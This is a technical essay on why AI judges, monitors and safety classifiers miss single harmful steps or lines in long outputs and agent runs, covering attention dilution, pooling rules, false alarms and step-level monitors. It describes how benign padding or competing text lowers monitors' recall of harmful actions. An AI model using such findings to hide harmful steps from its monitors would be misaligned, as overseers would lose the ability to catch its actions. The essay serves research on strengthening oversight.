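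The benchmark results also suggest that more reasoning may not fix holistic judgement. Turning on thinking mode raised Qwen3-32B's score from 38 to 46 percent on one set of research reports but lowered its overall average from 58 to 53 percent. GPT-5.2 scored well below Qwen3-Max, and Chen and colleagues suggest that stronger general abilities may not always make a model a better judge of long outputs. Reasoning clearly helped some monitors in the padding tests, but finding one harmful command is a different task from weighing the merits of a 10,000-token report.

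### Effects that look like dilution

A judge can do worse on long outputs for reasons other than dilution. Telling the causes apart requires changing one thing at a time:

| Effect | What the tester changes | What stays the same | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Amount of sound material | The fragment | Flawed and sound versions become harder to tell apart |
| Position effect | Place of the fragment | The fragment and total length | The judge catches it in some places more than others |
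| Preference for length | Amount of sound material | Whether the flaw is present | Flawed and sound versions both get better verdicts |
| Rarity | Share of flawed outputs in a series | Each output | The judge flags fewer outputs of both kinds |

The padding experiments partly separate dilution from position. When all the harmless work came first, the harmful part stayed near the end, but the monitors still missed it more often, so the weakness in the middle can't explain the whole loss. Padding on both sides mixes the two effects because it lengthens the transcript and also moves the harmful part towards the middle. The content of the extra material also matters. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) found that, at equal length, models perform worse when the surrounding text contains statements that compete with the evidence.

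A separate position effect arises when a judge compares two outputs. Chen and colleagues swapped the order of the outputs and counted how often the judge picked the same position again, contradicting its first choice. On creative writing, the rate ranged from 10.6 percent for Kimi-K2.6 to 78.7 percent for GPT-4o-mini. A judge that mostly picks the first text will miss a flaw half the time, even when the texts are short.

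Judges also make a different mistake, rewarding length or visible effort, which can happen even when no small part of the output is decisive. In one case from LongJudgeBench, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The 12,000-token answer was mostly general background, with only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human experts gave it 5.87. In a similar case from Plan-RewardBench, judges preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls over agents that answered directly.

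A preference for longer runs may also explain part of the "compliance inertia" in Plan-RewardBench. In most of its categories, the better and worse runs have almost the same average length, but in the safety category the worse runs average 2,233 tokens and the better ones 1,219. A judge that favoured the longer run would often choose the one with the violation. Padding the better runs with harmless turns until the lengths matched would show how much of the inertia remained.

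### Rare targets and human searchers

Human judges are also more likely to miss a flaw when flaws are rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes the experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) that drew wide attention to this effect. Non-experts searched cluttered images for tools in 2,000 trials where 2 percent of the images contained one, and in a few hundred where half did. They missed significantly more tools when tools were rare, and raised fewer false alarms. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across many later experiments, making targets rarer without changing anything else has raised miss rates from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent.

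Experts also miss more when targets are rare. Radiologists read 100 breast-screening cases twice, once as a batch and once scattered over months of normal work. Half of the 100 cases had cancer, but in normal work only three or four women in every 1,000 screened have it. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in normal work, more than double their rate in the batch. People can miss even rarer targets much more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-scanning game in which players found 92 percent of illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

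Psychologists distinguish two ways in which a searcher can get worse. With $R$ for recall, $F$ for the false alarm rate and $z$ for the function that converts a rate into its position on a standard normal curve, sensitivity $d'$ and criterion $c$ are

$$d' = z(R) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[z(R) + z(F)\bigr].$$

Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the searcher can tell a target from everything else, and the criterion, $c$, measures how reluctant the searcher is to report one. Someone with $d' = 2$ and $c = 0$ finds 84 percent of targets and raises false alarms on 16 percent of the other images. If $c$ rises to 1 and $d'$ stays at 2, the same person finds 50 percent of targets and raises false alarms on 2 percent of the other images. The difference between the two rates, $R - F$, drops from 0.68 to 0.48, although the person can still tell targets apart equally well.

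Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that searchers became much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. They found no reliable change in sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from other items. The true effect on reluctance may be smaller, since small studies reported the largest effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. The effect was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Reviewers at work rarely get such prompt feedback, so laboratory results may exaggerate the problem.

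Some misses have simpler causes. In one laboratory study, people who could correct their last response caught their own mistakes, which suggests that they had often answered too fast. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked whether their minds had wandered. Targets appeared in 10 percent of the displays for one group and 50 percent for the other. The 10 percent group missed a larger share of its targets, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of that difference. The participants got no feedback, and Caruso and colleagues found a weaker shift in criterion without feedback, so both explanations may be right.

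*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, found no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

A language model that judges each output in a fresh session can't get used to seeing sound outputs, so this kind of rarity should not affect it. But it can become more reluctant to flag anything as transcripts get longer, which would also lower recall. The padding tests did not measure false alarms precisely enough to separate the effect of this reluctance from that of a weaker ability to tell harmful transcripts from harmless ones.

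For a human reviewer, rarity and dilution are harder to separate. Someone who reads the 200-step run one step at a time is searching for a target that appears in 0.5 percent of the steps, and line 814 is one line in 1,200. Adding sound steps both dilutes the bad step and makes it rarer. If the findings on search carry over to reading code and logs, a long output would make the reviewer more reluctant to report a problem, even if every other output in the queue were flawed.

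## Why the signal weakens as the output grows

A judge can fail to report the missing ownership check on line 814 of the invoice diff for three reasons. While reading, it may give the line too little weight to notice the problem. When it combines what it has read into one verdict, the 1,199 sound lines may outweigh the bad one. Or the model's internal state may contain the right answer while the text it writes does not. Shorter inputs help with the first failure and a better rule for combining scores helps with the second, but neither will obviously help with the third.

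### Reading

Nearly all language-model judges are transformers, which process text with a mechanism called attention. At each token, many small units called attention heads collect information from the tokens before it. A head gives each of these $N$ tokens a score $s_j$, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{s_k}}.$$

The head then passes on an average of the tokens' contents, weighted by $a_j$. The weights have a fixed sum, so every added token takes some weight from the others.

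Suppose one token carries the evidence and scores $D$ higher than the other $N-1$ tokens, which all have the same score $s$. Its weight is

$$a^* = \frac{e^{s+D}}{e^{s+D} + (N-1)\,e^{s}} = \frac{e^{D}}{e^{D} + N - 1}.$$

With $D = 8$, the token gets about 0.75 of the head's attention among 1,000 tokens, but only 0.004 among 800,000, the most padding that researchers added in the monitor tests. To keep half the weight, the token needs an advantage of about $\ln N$ (*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, 2025), or 6.9 for 1,000 tokens and 13.6 for 800,000. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves more generally that if all scores stay within fixed bounds, every token's weight must eventually shrink in proportion to $1/N$.

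"Eventually" may mean a very long output. Training can give a head a larger advantage, and with $D = 20$ the weight is still 0.998 at 800,000 tokens. Even an 8-billion-parameter model has about a thousand heads, and a few sharp ones may be enough. Tokens just after the evidence can also attend to it while it is close and carry the information forward, so the final token doesn't have to attend to the original. A model that reasons before it answers can copy the suspicious line into its reasoning. Even at a weight of 0.004, later layers may still be able to use a small but distinctive contribution if the harmless tokens' contents roughly cancel out in the average.

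The formula shows how a judge could lose the fragment, but only measurements can show whether it does. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) reports that attention on the relevant text and accuracy both fall sharply as the context grows. Besides irrelevant text, models also attend heavily to certain positions, such as the first few tokens, whatever those contain. In one 4,096-token agent sample that *FocuSFT* (2026) examined, a conventionally fine-tuned model directed only 13.5 percent of its attention to the content of the context.

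In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) took such measurements inside judges. They hid harmful texts among harmless Wikipedia passages and tested 15 safety classifiers on them. As the whole text grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, recall fell by an average of 50 percentage points. In the six classifiers whose attention they analysed, the share of attention on the harmful text fell by a factor of only 3 to 5, although the whole text had grown 128-fold. The top 5 percent of attention heads accounted for 28 to 52 percent of the attention on the harmful text.

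To separate the effect of dilution from that of length, the researchers also filled the space with copies of the harmful text. Recall then fell from 85 to 68 percent, while with harmless filler it fell from 76 to 25 percent. Most of the loss with harmless filler therefore came from the harmful text's shrinking share of the whole, though length alone also lowered recall.

As texts grew longer, the classifiers seem to have become worse at recognizing harm and to have applied a higher threshold for reporting it. At 250 words, the strict setting of one classifier, Qwen3Guard-Gen, caught 88 percent of harmful texts and wrongly flagged 15 percent of harmless ones. At 32,000 words, it caught 33 percent and wrongly flagged 5 percent. Its sensitivity $d'$ fell from 2.2 to 1.2, and its criterion $c$ rose from −0.1 to 1.0. False alarms became rarer in 11 of the 15 classifiers. Most of the other four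 often gave no readable verdict on long texts, which the researchers counted as an error.

Lost attention seems to explain only part of this. When Chen, Wu and Hu removed the filler, recall across all lengths rose from 48 to 70 percent. When they kept the filler but multiplied the final token's attention to the harmful text by eight in the heads most specialized in finding it, recall rose by only 6.4 points. The same change in randomly chosen heads did not help. An eightfold boost more than reverses the average fall in attention, so recall should have risen much more if lost attention in those heads were the whole problem. The filler may already have affected the result in other heads or at earlier tokens.

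*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* tested whether small models could find a code number hidden in a long text. One model with 1.5 billion parameters stayed at 96 percent accuracy or better with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler. When statements worded like the evidence replaced the filler, its accuracy dropped to between 11 and 21 percent. The most damaging statements gave a different number for the item in the question. Across five models, attention on the evidence explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in the loss, while the logarithm of length explained at most 8 percent.

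The softmax formula allows for this. If nine other tokens among the 1,000 score as high as the relevant one, its weight is

$$\frac{e^8}{10\,e^8 + 990} \approx 0.10,$$

down from 0.75 without any increase in length. It would take about 28,000 tokens of neutral text to do the same damage.

A large diff is full of such competitors. Line 814 may sit among dozens of correct access checks that look much like it. The retrieval task was also easier in one respect, because the question named the item to look for. A judge looking for any error gets no such cue, so the bad line's score advantage may be small to begin with. Neutral filler could then do more harm than it did in the retrieval test, as it evidently did with the safety classifiers.

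### Combining the part scores

Now suppose a judge reads all 400 parts of an output well and gives each a suspicion score. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for harmless parts and 4 for the decisive part. A pooling rule combines the 400 scores into one, and the judge flags the output if that score exceeds a threshold, chosen so that the judge flags 5 percent of sound outputs.

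If the rule is the mean, the pooled score of a sound output has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$, and the threshold is $1.645 \times 0.05 = 0.082$. The decisive part raises the expected mean by only $4/400 = 0.01$, or a fifth of a standard deviation. With $Z$ for a standard normal variable, recall is

$$P(Z > 1.645 - 0.2) \approx 7\%,$$

barely more than the false alarm rate.

If the rule is the maximum, the threshold $t$ has to satisfy $\Phi(t)^{400} = 0.95$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a harmless part scores below $t$. This gives $t \approx 3.66$, and the decisive part exceeds it with probability

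$$P(Z > 3.66 - 4) \approx 63\%.$$

Chance flags on other parts bring the total to 65 percent. A judge that knew in advance which part to check could use a threshold of 1.645 and catch 99 percent. The difference is the price of not knowing where to look, and it grows with the number of parts:

| Number of parts | Caught by the mean | Caught by the maximum, through the decisive part |
|---|---|---|
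| 6 | 50% | 95% |
| 25 | 20% | 87% |
| 400 | 7% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 34% |

The individual scores are equally good in every row, so dilution can occur even if the judge reads each part of a long output as well as it would read a short one. Taking the maximum score slows the loss of signal but does not stop it.

The maximum is the wrong rule when a fault is spread across the whole output. Suppose no part is badly wrong, but the whole output is slightly careless and each of the 400 parts scores 0.2 higher on average. The mean catches 99 percent of such outputs and the maximum only 10 percent. The evidence is as strong as before in the sense that the squares of the shifts still add up to 16, so a judge that knew the pattern would catch 99 percent in both cases. But the shifts themselves add up to 80 instead of 4. If a total of 4 were spread over all the parts, the mean would catch 7 percent,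 and the maximum would do no better than chance.

A developer who doesn't know which kind of fault to expect can use both rules, each with a false alarm rate of 2.5 percent. The pair would catch at least 57 percent of the concentrated faults and 98 percent of the spread-out ones. The detection lost by using both rules is small compared with the loss from choosing the wrong one.

### How false alarms multiply

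The maximum needs its high threshold because every part is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a judge flags an output whenever it flags any of the $K$ parts, and wrongly flags each sound part with probability $\alpha$. If its errors are independent, the false alarm rate for whole outputs is

$$F = 1 - (1-\alpha)^K,$$

a result that *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) derives for monitors of multi-agent systems. For 200-step runs, an $\alpha$ of 1 percent makes $F$ 87 percent. To keep $F$ at 5 percent, the judge could wrongly flag only about one sound step in 3,900.

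The assumption of independence probably overstates how many runs will have false alarms. A judge that misinterprets an unusual tool is likely to flag it every time it appears, so its false alarms will cluster in the same runs. In the extreme case, where the judge flags either every step of a run or none, a 1 percent rate per step would mean false alarms in only 1 percent of runs.

*Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes two ways to set thresholds without assuming independence. It studies image generators that refine a picture over many steps, but the same statistics apply here. The Bonferroni method divides the permitted false alarm rate among the steps, so a 5 percent rate over 200 steps allows 0.025 percent per step. The other method records the highest score in each of many sound runs and sets the threshold so that only 5 percent of those scores exceed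 it. This method can be less strict because it takes clustering into account.

The second method works only if new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold, including in length. A threshold that gives a 5 percent false alarm rate on 30-step runs would give a 29 percent rate on 200-step runs if errors are independent across steps.

### Pooling in real detectors

Google DeepMind's work on Gemini shows both kinds of failure. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier whose input is a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Because the model computes these anyway, a probe adds very little computation.

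Write $x_j$ for the activations at token $j$ of $n$, and $y_j$ for the same activations after a small neural network has transformed them. The vectors $w$, $q_h$ and $v_h$ are learned, with one pair $q_h, v_h$ for each head $h$ of the probe. Four of the pooling rules were:

- mean: $\displaystyle \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j$
- attention: $\displaystyle \sum_h \frac{\sum_j e^{q_h^\top y_j}\, v_h^\top y_j}{\sum_j e^{q_h^\top y_j}}$
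- MultiMax: $\displaystyle \sum_h \max_j\, v_h^\top y_j$
- rolling window, shown for one head: $\displaystyle \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q^\top y_j}\, v^\top y_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q^\top y_j}}$

The last rule takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of around 900,000 tokens, in which a single request came before, after or between whole code repositories.

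| Pooling rule | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Rolling window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention, long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The probes differ little on short attacks. On long ones, the mean almost completely fails to detect them, as the calculation with normal scores predicts. Attention pooling does nearly as badly, presumably because its softmax spreads over the added tokens. The 20-head MultiMax probe instead raises too many false alarms on long prompts, flagging 82 percent of ordinary long prompts but only 1.1 percent of ordinary short ones. Random errors alone would raise a rate of 1.1 percent to about 67 percent on prompts a hundred times longer, so the added length could account for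 most of the increase. Averaging over ten tokens seems to remove many isolated errors while keeping a harmful request visible.

The last row of the table shows that the training data matters as well as the formula. With long prompts in its training data, the attention probe missed only 1.3 percent of long attacks. Training on them was 22 times as expensive, so Kramár and colleagues preferred to change the pooling rule. Dilution by attention pooling looks fixable for a developer who can afford the training.

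These probes screen what users send to Gemini, not what it produces. A request for help with an attack is usually recognizable on its own, but line 814 is not. The 3 percent miss rate is therefore a poor guide to how a probe would do on agent runs or diffs.

In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) tested pooling methods in detectors that use activations to recognize answers containing false claims. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Taking the maximum of each learned feature over all tokens gave a higher AUC than taking the mean in all 12 combinations of model and short-answer dataset, with average gains of 1.5 to 2.1 points. The maximum also gave a higher AUC in all six tests on longer answers. When the length limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, its advantage grew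 from 8 to 12 points for one model but shrank slightly for another. The prompts and the share of false answers also differed between the two limits, so the effect of length remains uncertain.

The order of operations mattered. When Fujikawa and Sato took the maximum of the raw activations and then applied the neural network, the result was worse than with the mean in 9 of the 12 short-answer tests. The maximum helps once the detector has learned which features are related to errors, but a large raw activation may have nothing to do with them.

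Their analysis also suggests that averaging weakens learning as well as detection. Training adjusts a network according to the gradient, which measures how much each adjustment would change the output. If only $s$ of $T$ tokens are informative, max pooling gives a larger gradient than mean pooling, by a factor that grows at least in proportion to $T/s$. The proof covers only flawed outputs and assumes that uninformative tokens contribute nothing, which will rarely be true of real text.

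Max pooling does worse than other pooling methods when the evidence is spread out. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) classified conversations by whether they could lead to serious harm, a judgement that often depends on the whole exchange. Mean, attention and softmax-weighted pooling generally beat rules based on the maximum. On some medical data, the maximum-based rules did almost as well, possibly because specific words were enough to decide the label.

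A probe could learn from data where to look, but this does not always work. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, trained probes to recognize unsafe answers from 600 examples per dataset. They described each activation by its angles to a fixed set of reference examples. With these features, learned attention pooling consistently did worse than the plain mean, and on one dataset it fell furthest behind on long answers. Giving the rare unsafe examples more weight in training reduced the gap but did not close it. With ordinary activations, the two methods performed about equally, so the result is stronger evidence about this combination of features and data than about attention pooling in general.

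The maximum rule can be used without a probe. Chen, Wu and Hu cut long texts into pieces of 64 to 512 words, ran each classifier on every piece, and flagged the whole text if any piece was flagged. They chose the piece size separately for each classifier and text length, and could also choose not to cut the text. On their main test, as texts grew from 250 to 32,000 words, the F1 score, which combines recall and precision, fell from 83 to 40 without this method and from 85 to 79 with it. The weakest classifiers gained most, and the two that were already robust gained almost nothing.

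That test favors the rule, however, because the researchers had removed every Wikipedia passage that any of their screening classifiers flagged, leaving few that were likely to cause a false alarm. When they used real chats, code or Chinese text as filler instead, F1 still rose by 12 to 24 points. It would be useful to know the false alarm rate on long, unfiltered agent runs, since a 64-word piece can look dangerous merely because the explanation is in the piece before it.

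### Reporting

A judge may also process the fragment correctly and fail to mention it. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) traced how two judge models of 7 and 8 billion parameters arrive at a rating for a summary. They planted small errors, such as a wrong name, then replaced activations from the faulty version with the matching activations from the correct one. They could tell where the error took effect by seeing which replacements restored the original rating.

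The first few of the 32 layers registered the error at the altered word. Attention in the middle layers carried the information to the final position, and the rating formed only around layer 25 or 26. A judge can therefore represent an error many layers before it forms a rating, and the information can be lost in between. The study includes only summaries whose rating changed when the error was added, so it does not show how often this loss happens or explain why judges miss errors.

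*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for information that is present in a judge model but missing from its answer. The researchers gave seven models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters annotated failed runs from Who&When and asked for the faulty step with three different prompts. They also trained a linear probe, which scores each step from the activations at its last token and picks the highest-scoring step. The table gives the range over the seven models, using the best of the three prompts for each.

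| Method | Correct step, runs averaging 9 steps | Correct step, runs averaging 29 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompt | 11–24% | 4–18% |
| Probe | 37–48% | 18–29% |
| Grafting | 22–38% | 11–29% |

The probe beat the best prompt for every model on both sets. Grafting is meant to get the model itself to give the better answer. The researchers used training runs to find two groups of attention heads. Heads in the first group were those whose attention most often peaked at the faulty step, and heads in the second strongly influenced which step number the model wrote. For a new run, the researchers took the step where most of the first group peaked and adjusted the second group's output to favour that step's number. Grafting also beat the best prompt in all 14 comparisons, without any labels for the new runs.

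Zheng and colleagues' name for the difference between probe and prompt, a "knows-but-won't-say" gap, is too strong. The probe learned from labelled runs what the annotators tend to mark, while the prompted model had no such training. If annotators often blame early steps or a particular agent, a probe can learn that pattern without representing why the run failed. A classifier trained on the same labels but given only the step number and the agent's name would show how much of the gap such patterns explain. Grafting is better evidence because it uses where the model's own heads attend, but it too needs labelled runs to select the heads.

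The test sets were also small. Judging by the scores, they held about 63 short and 28 long runs, so one long run is worth 3.6 points. For the largest model, Qwen 7B, grafting improved on the best prompt by exactly one long run. The researchers fitted probes at two places in every layer, and picking the best of dozens on so few test runs would inflate the score. With simple prompts, frontier models already name the correct step about as often as these probes find it. It is not known whether a frontier judge's activations contain more information than its answers, and only someone with access to those activations can test this.

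## Judging an agent's run step by step

If an agent deletes the live files at step 137 of a 200-step run, a judge that reads the run after it has finished can only report the loss. A step-level judge can read each command before the agent executes it, so it could in principle block the deletion. It also assesses one step at a time, which gives the 199 sound steps less chance to outweigh the bad one. How well it does either depends heavily on how the developer sets it up.

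### Designing a step-level judge

The developer first has to decide what counts as a step. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent's reasoning, its tool call and the tool's response as one step. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) counts each message from the agent as a step and doesn't ask the judge to assess the tools' responses. In *StepShield*, the judge assesses a proposed action before the agent carries it out. Including the tool's response makes step 137 easier to judge, since the response may list the deleted files, but the judge then can't give a verdict until after the damage is done.

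The judge also needs some history. If it sees only the current step, it can't detect that the folder contains a link, even if a directory listing showed the link at step 120. Showing it everything so far brings back the problem of long inputs. *TRAJDEBUG* compromises by giving its judge the task and the current step in full, summaries of the two previous steps, and a brief record of everything earlier. Once a run is over, a judge can also read the later steps to check whether the agent undid a mistake.

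A judge that stops at the first error reads less and gives one clear answer, but it can name the wrong step, because failed runs often contain several errors and most of them don't matter. In the 50 failed runs that annotators examined for *TRAJDEBUG*, agents later repaired 62 percent of the errors other than the critical one, and another 7 percent had no effect on later steps. If a run had eight errors, each equally likely to be the critical one, a judge that could recognize every error but stopped at the first would name the right step one time in eight.

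An early error can also make later steps wrong. If an agent misreads a price at step 4 and adds it to a total at step 5, the total is wrong even though the addition is correct. Fan and colleagues label steps that depend on an error as wrong until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. Labeling only the original mistake as wrong would let step 5 pass. They also allow a neutral label, for instance when a valid web address returns an error page.

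### A direct comparison with holistic judges

*Time to REFLECT* compares holistic and step-level judgement on research agents, which search for evidence and write a report. The researchers started with runs and reports from strong agents. A language model made one local edit to each to introduce a known kind of error, and two annotators checked every pair of original and edited versions. This produced 140 pairs with an error in the agent's reasoning, 132 with an error in its use of tools and 200 with an error in the report. A judge scored the two versions separately and was counted as correct only if it gave the original the higher score.

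Holistic judges did badly. The best of 14 models was right on 46 percent of the reasoning errors, 55 percent of the tool errors and 48 percent of the report errors. Two models did not get a single reasoning error right. The researchers then tested four models on single steps and passages, both with a rubric that listed the qualities to rate and without one:

| Model | Whole run | One step | Whole report | One passage |
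|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, rubric | 0.7% | 20.0% | 14.5% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, no rubric | 3.6% | 25.7% | 10.5% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, rubric | 0.0% | 21.4% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, no rubric | 0.0% | 34.3% | 14.5% | 37.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, rubric | 24.1% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no rubric | 25.0% | 55.7% | 12.5% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.4, rubric | 37.1% | 55.7% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
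| GPT-5.4, no rubric | 22.9% | 56.4% | 32.0% | 34.8% |

The figures for runs seem to cover only the reasoning errors, since the holistic scores with a rubric are identical to those on the 140 reasoning pairs. Localized judgement scored higher than holistic judgement in all 16 comparisons, by 19 to 34 points on runs and 3 to 24 points on reports. On reports, the two strongest models gained much only when they had the rubric. GPT-5.4 gained 17 points from looking at one passage when it had a rubric, but only 3 points when it didn't.

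The two methods also caught different errors. Localized judges were better at catching repeated searches, omitted evidence, poor wording and incomplete coverage. Holistic judges were better at catching passages that drifted off topic and "shallow reflection", where the agent restates its findings without working out what is still missing. A judge that sees the earlier steps can tell that a search repeats an old one. The harm from a shallow reflection may only become clear in the later steps, which the localized judge never saw.

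These gains are large partly because the scoring favours the localized judges. Random guessing would get half the pairs right, so it can't explain Qwen3-32B's score of zero. The model probably gave both versions of almost every run the same score, and a tie counts as a miss. Both kinds of judge use about equally fine-grained scales. Without a rubric, for example, both score from 1 to 10. But one edit in a long run will often leave the overall score unchanged, while it can easily change the score of the edited step.

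Correcting for this requires knowing how often each judge preferred the edited version, which the paper doesn't report. Suppose GPT-5.4 with a rubric preferred the edited version in 3 percent of whole runs and tied on about 60 percent, but preferred the edited step in 24 percent of pairs and tied on about 20 percent. Its net preference for the originals would then be 34 points on whole runs and 32 on single steps, so judging single steps would lose its advantage. These invented numbers are extreme but consistent with the published ones. How much ties matter depends on the use. A developer choosing between two runs gets no help from a tie, but can still pick the better one half the time by guessing.

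A more serious problem is that the step-level judge did not have to search the run for the edited step. The published prompts give it the research question, all the steps before the edit, and one candidate for the next step, either the original or the edited version. If the judge gives a good summary step 9 out of 10 and the edited version 8, that counts as a success. But if it gives a sound search step elsewhere in the run a 6, a developer who looks for the lowest score will go to the wrong step. The researchers recorded where they made each edit, so they could test for this, but they report no localization scores.

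Some of the holistic misses may also be reasonable. One sample edit changes "admits" to "admit" in a report on differential equations, and a judge that gives the whole report the same score as before has arguably made no mistake. In the edited runs, the researchers left all later steps unchanged, so the agent carries on as if the error had never happened. Few of these edits would count as decisive, but some plainly matter, such as one that replaces selenate with selenite, a different compound, in a report on fertilizing crops.

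The comparison therefore supports a weak form of the third premise, that a judge directed to the right part notices an error more often. It provides little evidence about a judge that has to work through all 200 steps.

### Flagging a bad step in time

*StepShield* tests something closer to that task. Its judges read each run in order, see no later steps, and stop at their first flag. Write $s_r$ for the step where the agent first breaks the rules and $s_d$ for the step the judge flags. The early intervention rate is the share of flagged harmful runs in which the flag comes at the violation or at most $k$ steps later:

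$$\mathrm{EIR}_k = \frac{\text{number of harmful runs with } s_r \le s_d \le s_r + k}{\text{number of harmful runs that the judge flags}}.$$

A flag before $s_r$ earns no credit, because the agent has not yet done anything wrong. On 108 held-out harmful runs, GPT-4.1-mini reached a rate of 0.89 with $k = 3$. Since it flagged 95 percent of these runs, it caught about 85 percent of the violations in time. The pattern-matching detector has high recall, but its rate was only 0.23, no better than flagging a random step (0.24). On average, its flag came five steps before the violation. Most of its apparent detections were false alarms in runs that happened to go wrong later.

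A window of three steps is too long for some kinds of harm. If an agent deletes files with a single command, a flag on the next step comes too late. On a larger and harder set with 639 harmful runs, the same judge's rate fell from 0.59 with $k = 3$ to 0.34 with $k = 1$. It also flagged 36 percent of the sound runs in that set, against 5.6 percent in the smaller one, so its absolute scores depend strongly on the choice of runs.

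The researchers used the larger set to vary how much history the judge saw:

| Earlier steps shown | Early intervention rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 58% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 60% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 62% |
| All | 0.55 | 60% |

Some history seems to help. *StepShield* attributes the drop in the last row to irrelevant early steps that dilute the signal, but the evidence for this is thin. The judge flagged roughly 390 of the harmful runs, which gives each rate a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the difference between 0.59 and 0.55 could be chance. No run had more than 20 steps, so even the full history was short. These results don't support five steps as a general recommendation. In the running example, a judge shown only the last five steps would not see the directory listing from step 120 when it judged step 137.

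The rate also fell with length, from 0.71 for runs of 3 to 8 steps to 0.59 for 9 to 14 steps and 0.47 for 15 to 20 steps. This could happen without dilution. A run of eight steps or fewer leaves little room for a late flag, and longer runs have more sound steps before the violation that the judge could wrongly flag. If the judge wrongly flagged 3.5 percent of sound steps, independently of one another, it would flag about 36 percent of sound runs of average length, as it did here. It would then flag too early in 7 percent of runs with two sound steps before the violation, but in 25 percent of runs with eight. Consistent with this, the rate was lower when the violation came late in the run (0.49) than when it came early (0.68).

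Language models wrote these runs, with instructions to break the rules at a chosen step. Three security engineers reviewed 100 of the harmful runs, and their consensus judgments had an early intervention rate of 0.92. People and models would probably do worse on real logs, which are messier.

### Finding the step that made a run fail

A developer who already knows that a run failed has a different problem, which is to find the step at fault. Zhang and colleagues tested three procedures on the 184 failed runs of Who&When, using GPT-4o as the judge:

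- **All at once:** the judge reads the whole log and names the responsible agent and step.
- **Step by step:** the judge reads the log in order, decides at each step whether it contains a mistake, and stops at the first one it finds.
- **Binary search:** the judge decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step is left.

The table averages the results over the two parts of the dataset, with and without the task's correct answer in the prompt. The token counts are for the part with longer runs.

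| Procedure | Right agent | Right step | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% | 87,720 |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% | 34,659 |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% | – |

Of the three procedures, reading the whole log at once was the most accurate at identifying the responsible agent but the least accurate at finding the decisive step. Judging step by step found that step more often, but it used five times as many tokens and barely beat guessing. On runs of more than 90 steps, all three procedures had close to zero accuracy at finding the step. Zhang and colleagues also combined two of them, first naming the agent from the whole log and then checking only that agent's steps. On the longer runs, this raised exact-step accuracy from 7.9 to 12.3 percent but used about 149,000 tokens.

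TRAIL, also from 2025, combined a taxonomy of errors with runs that people had annotated. Later studies still use Who&When, so progress since then can be followed. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues tested newer models on a sample of its runs. They don't say which prompt produced the newer models' scores, but it was probably the step-by-step one, because the small models' scores in the same table exactly match their step-by-step scores.

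| Judge | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 15–26% | 7–9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% |

The sample has only about 28 long runs, and the best and worst of the five newer models differ by four of them, so the models' order on long runs means little. The improvement since GPT-4o is too large to be due to sampling chance, but the best judge still misses the labelled step in about half of the short runs and three fifths of the long ones.

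### How much the procedure matters

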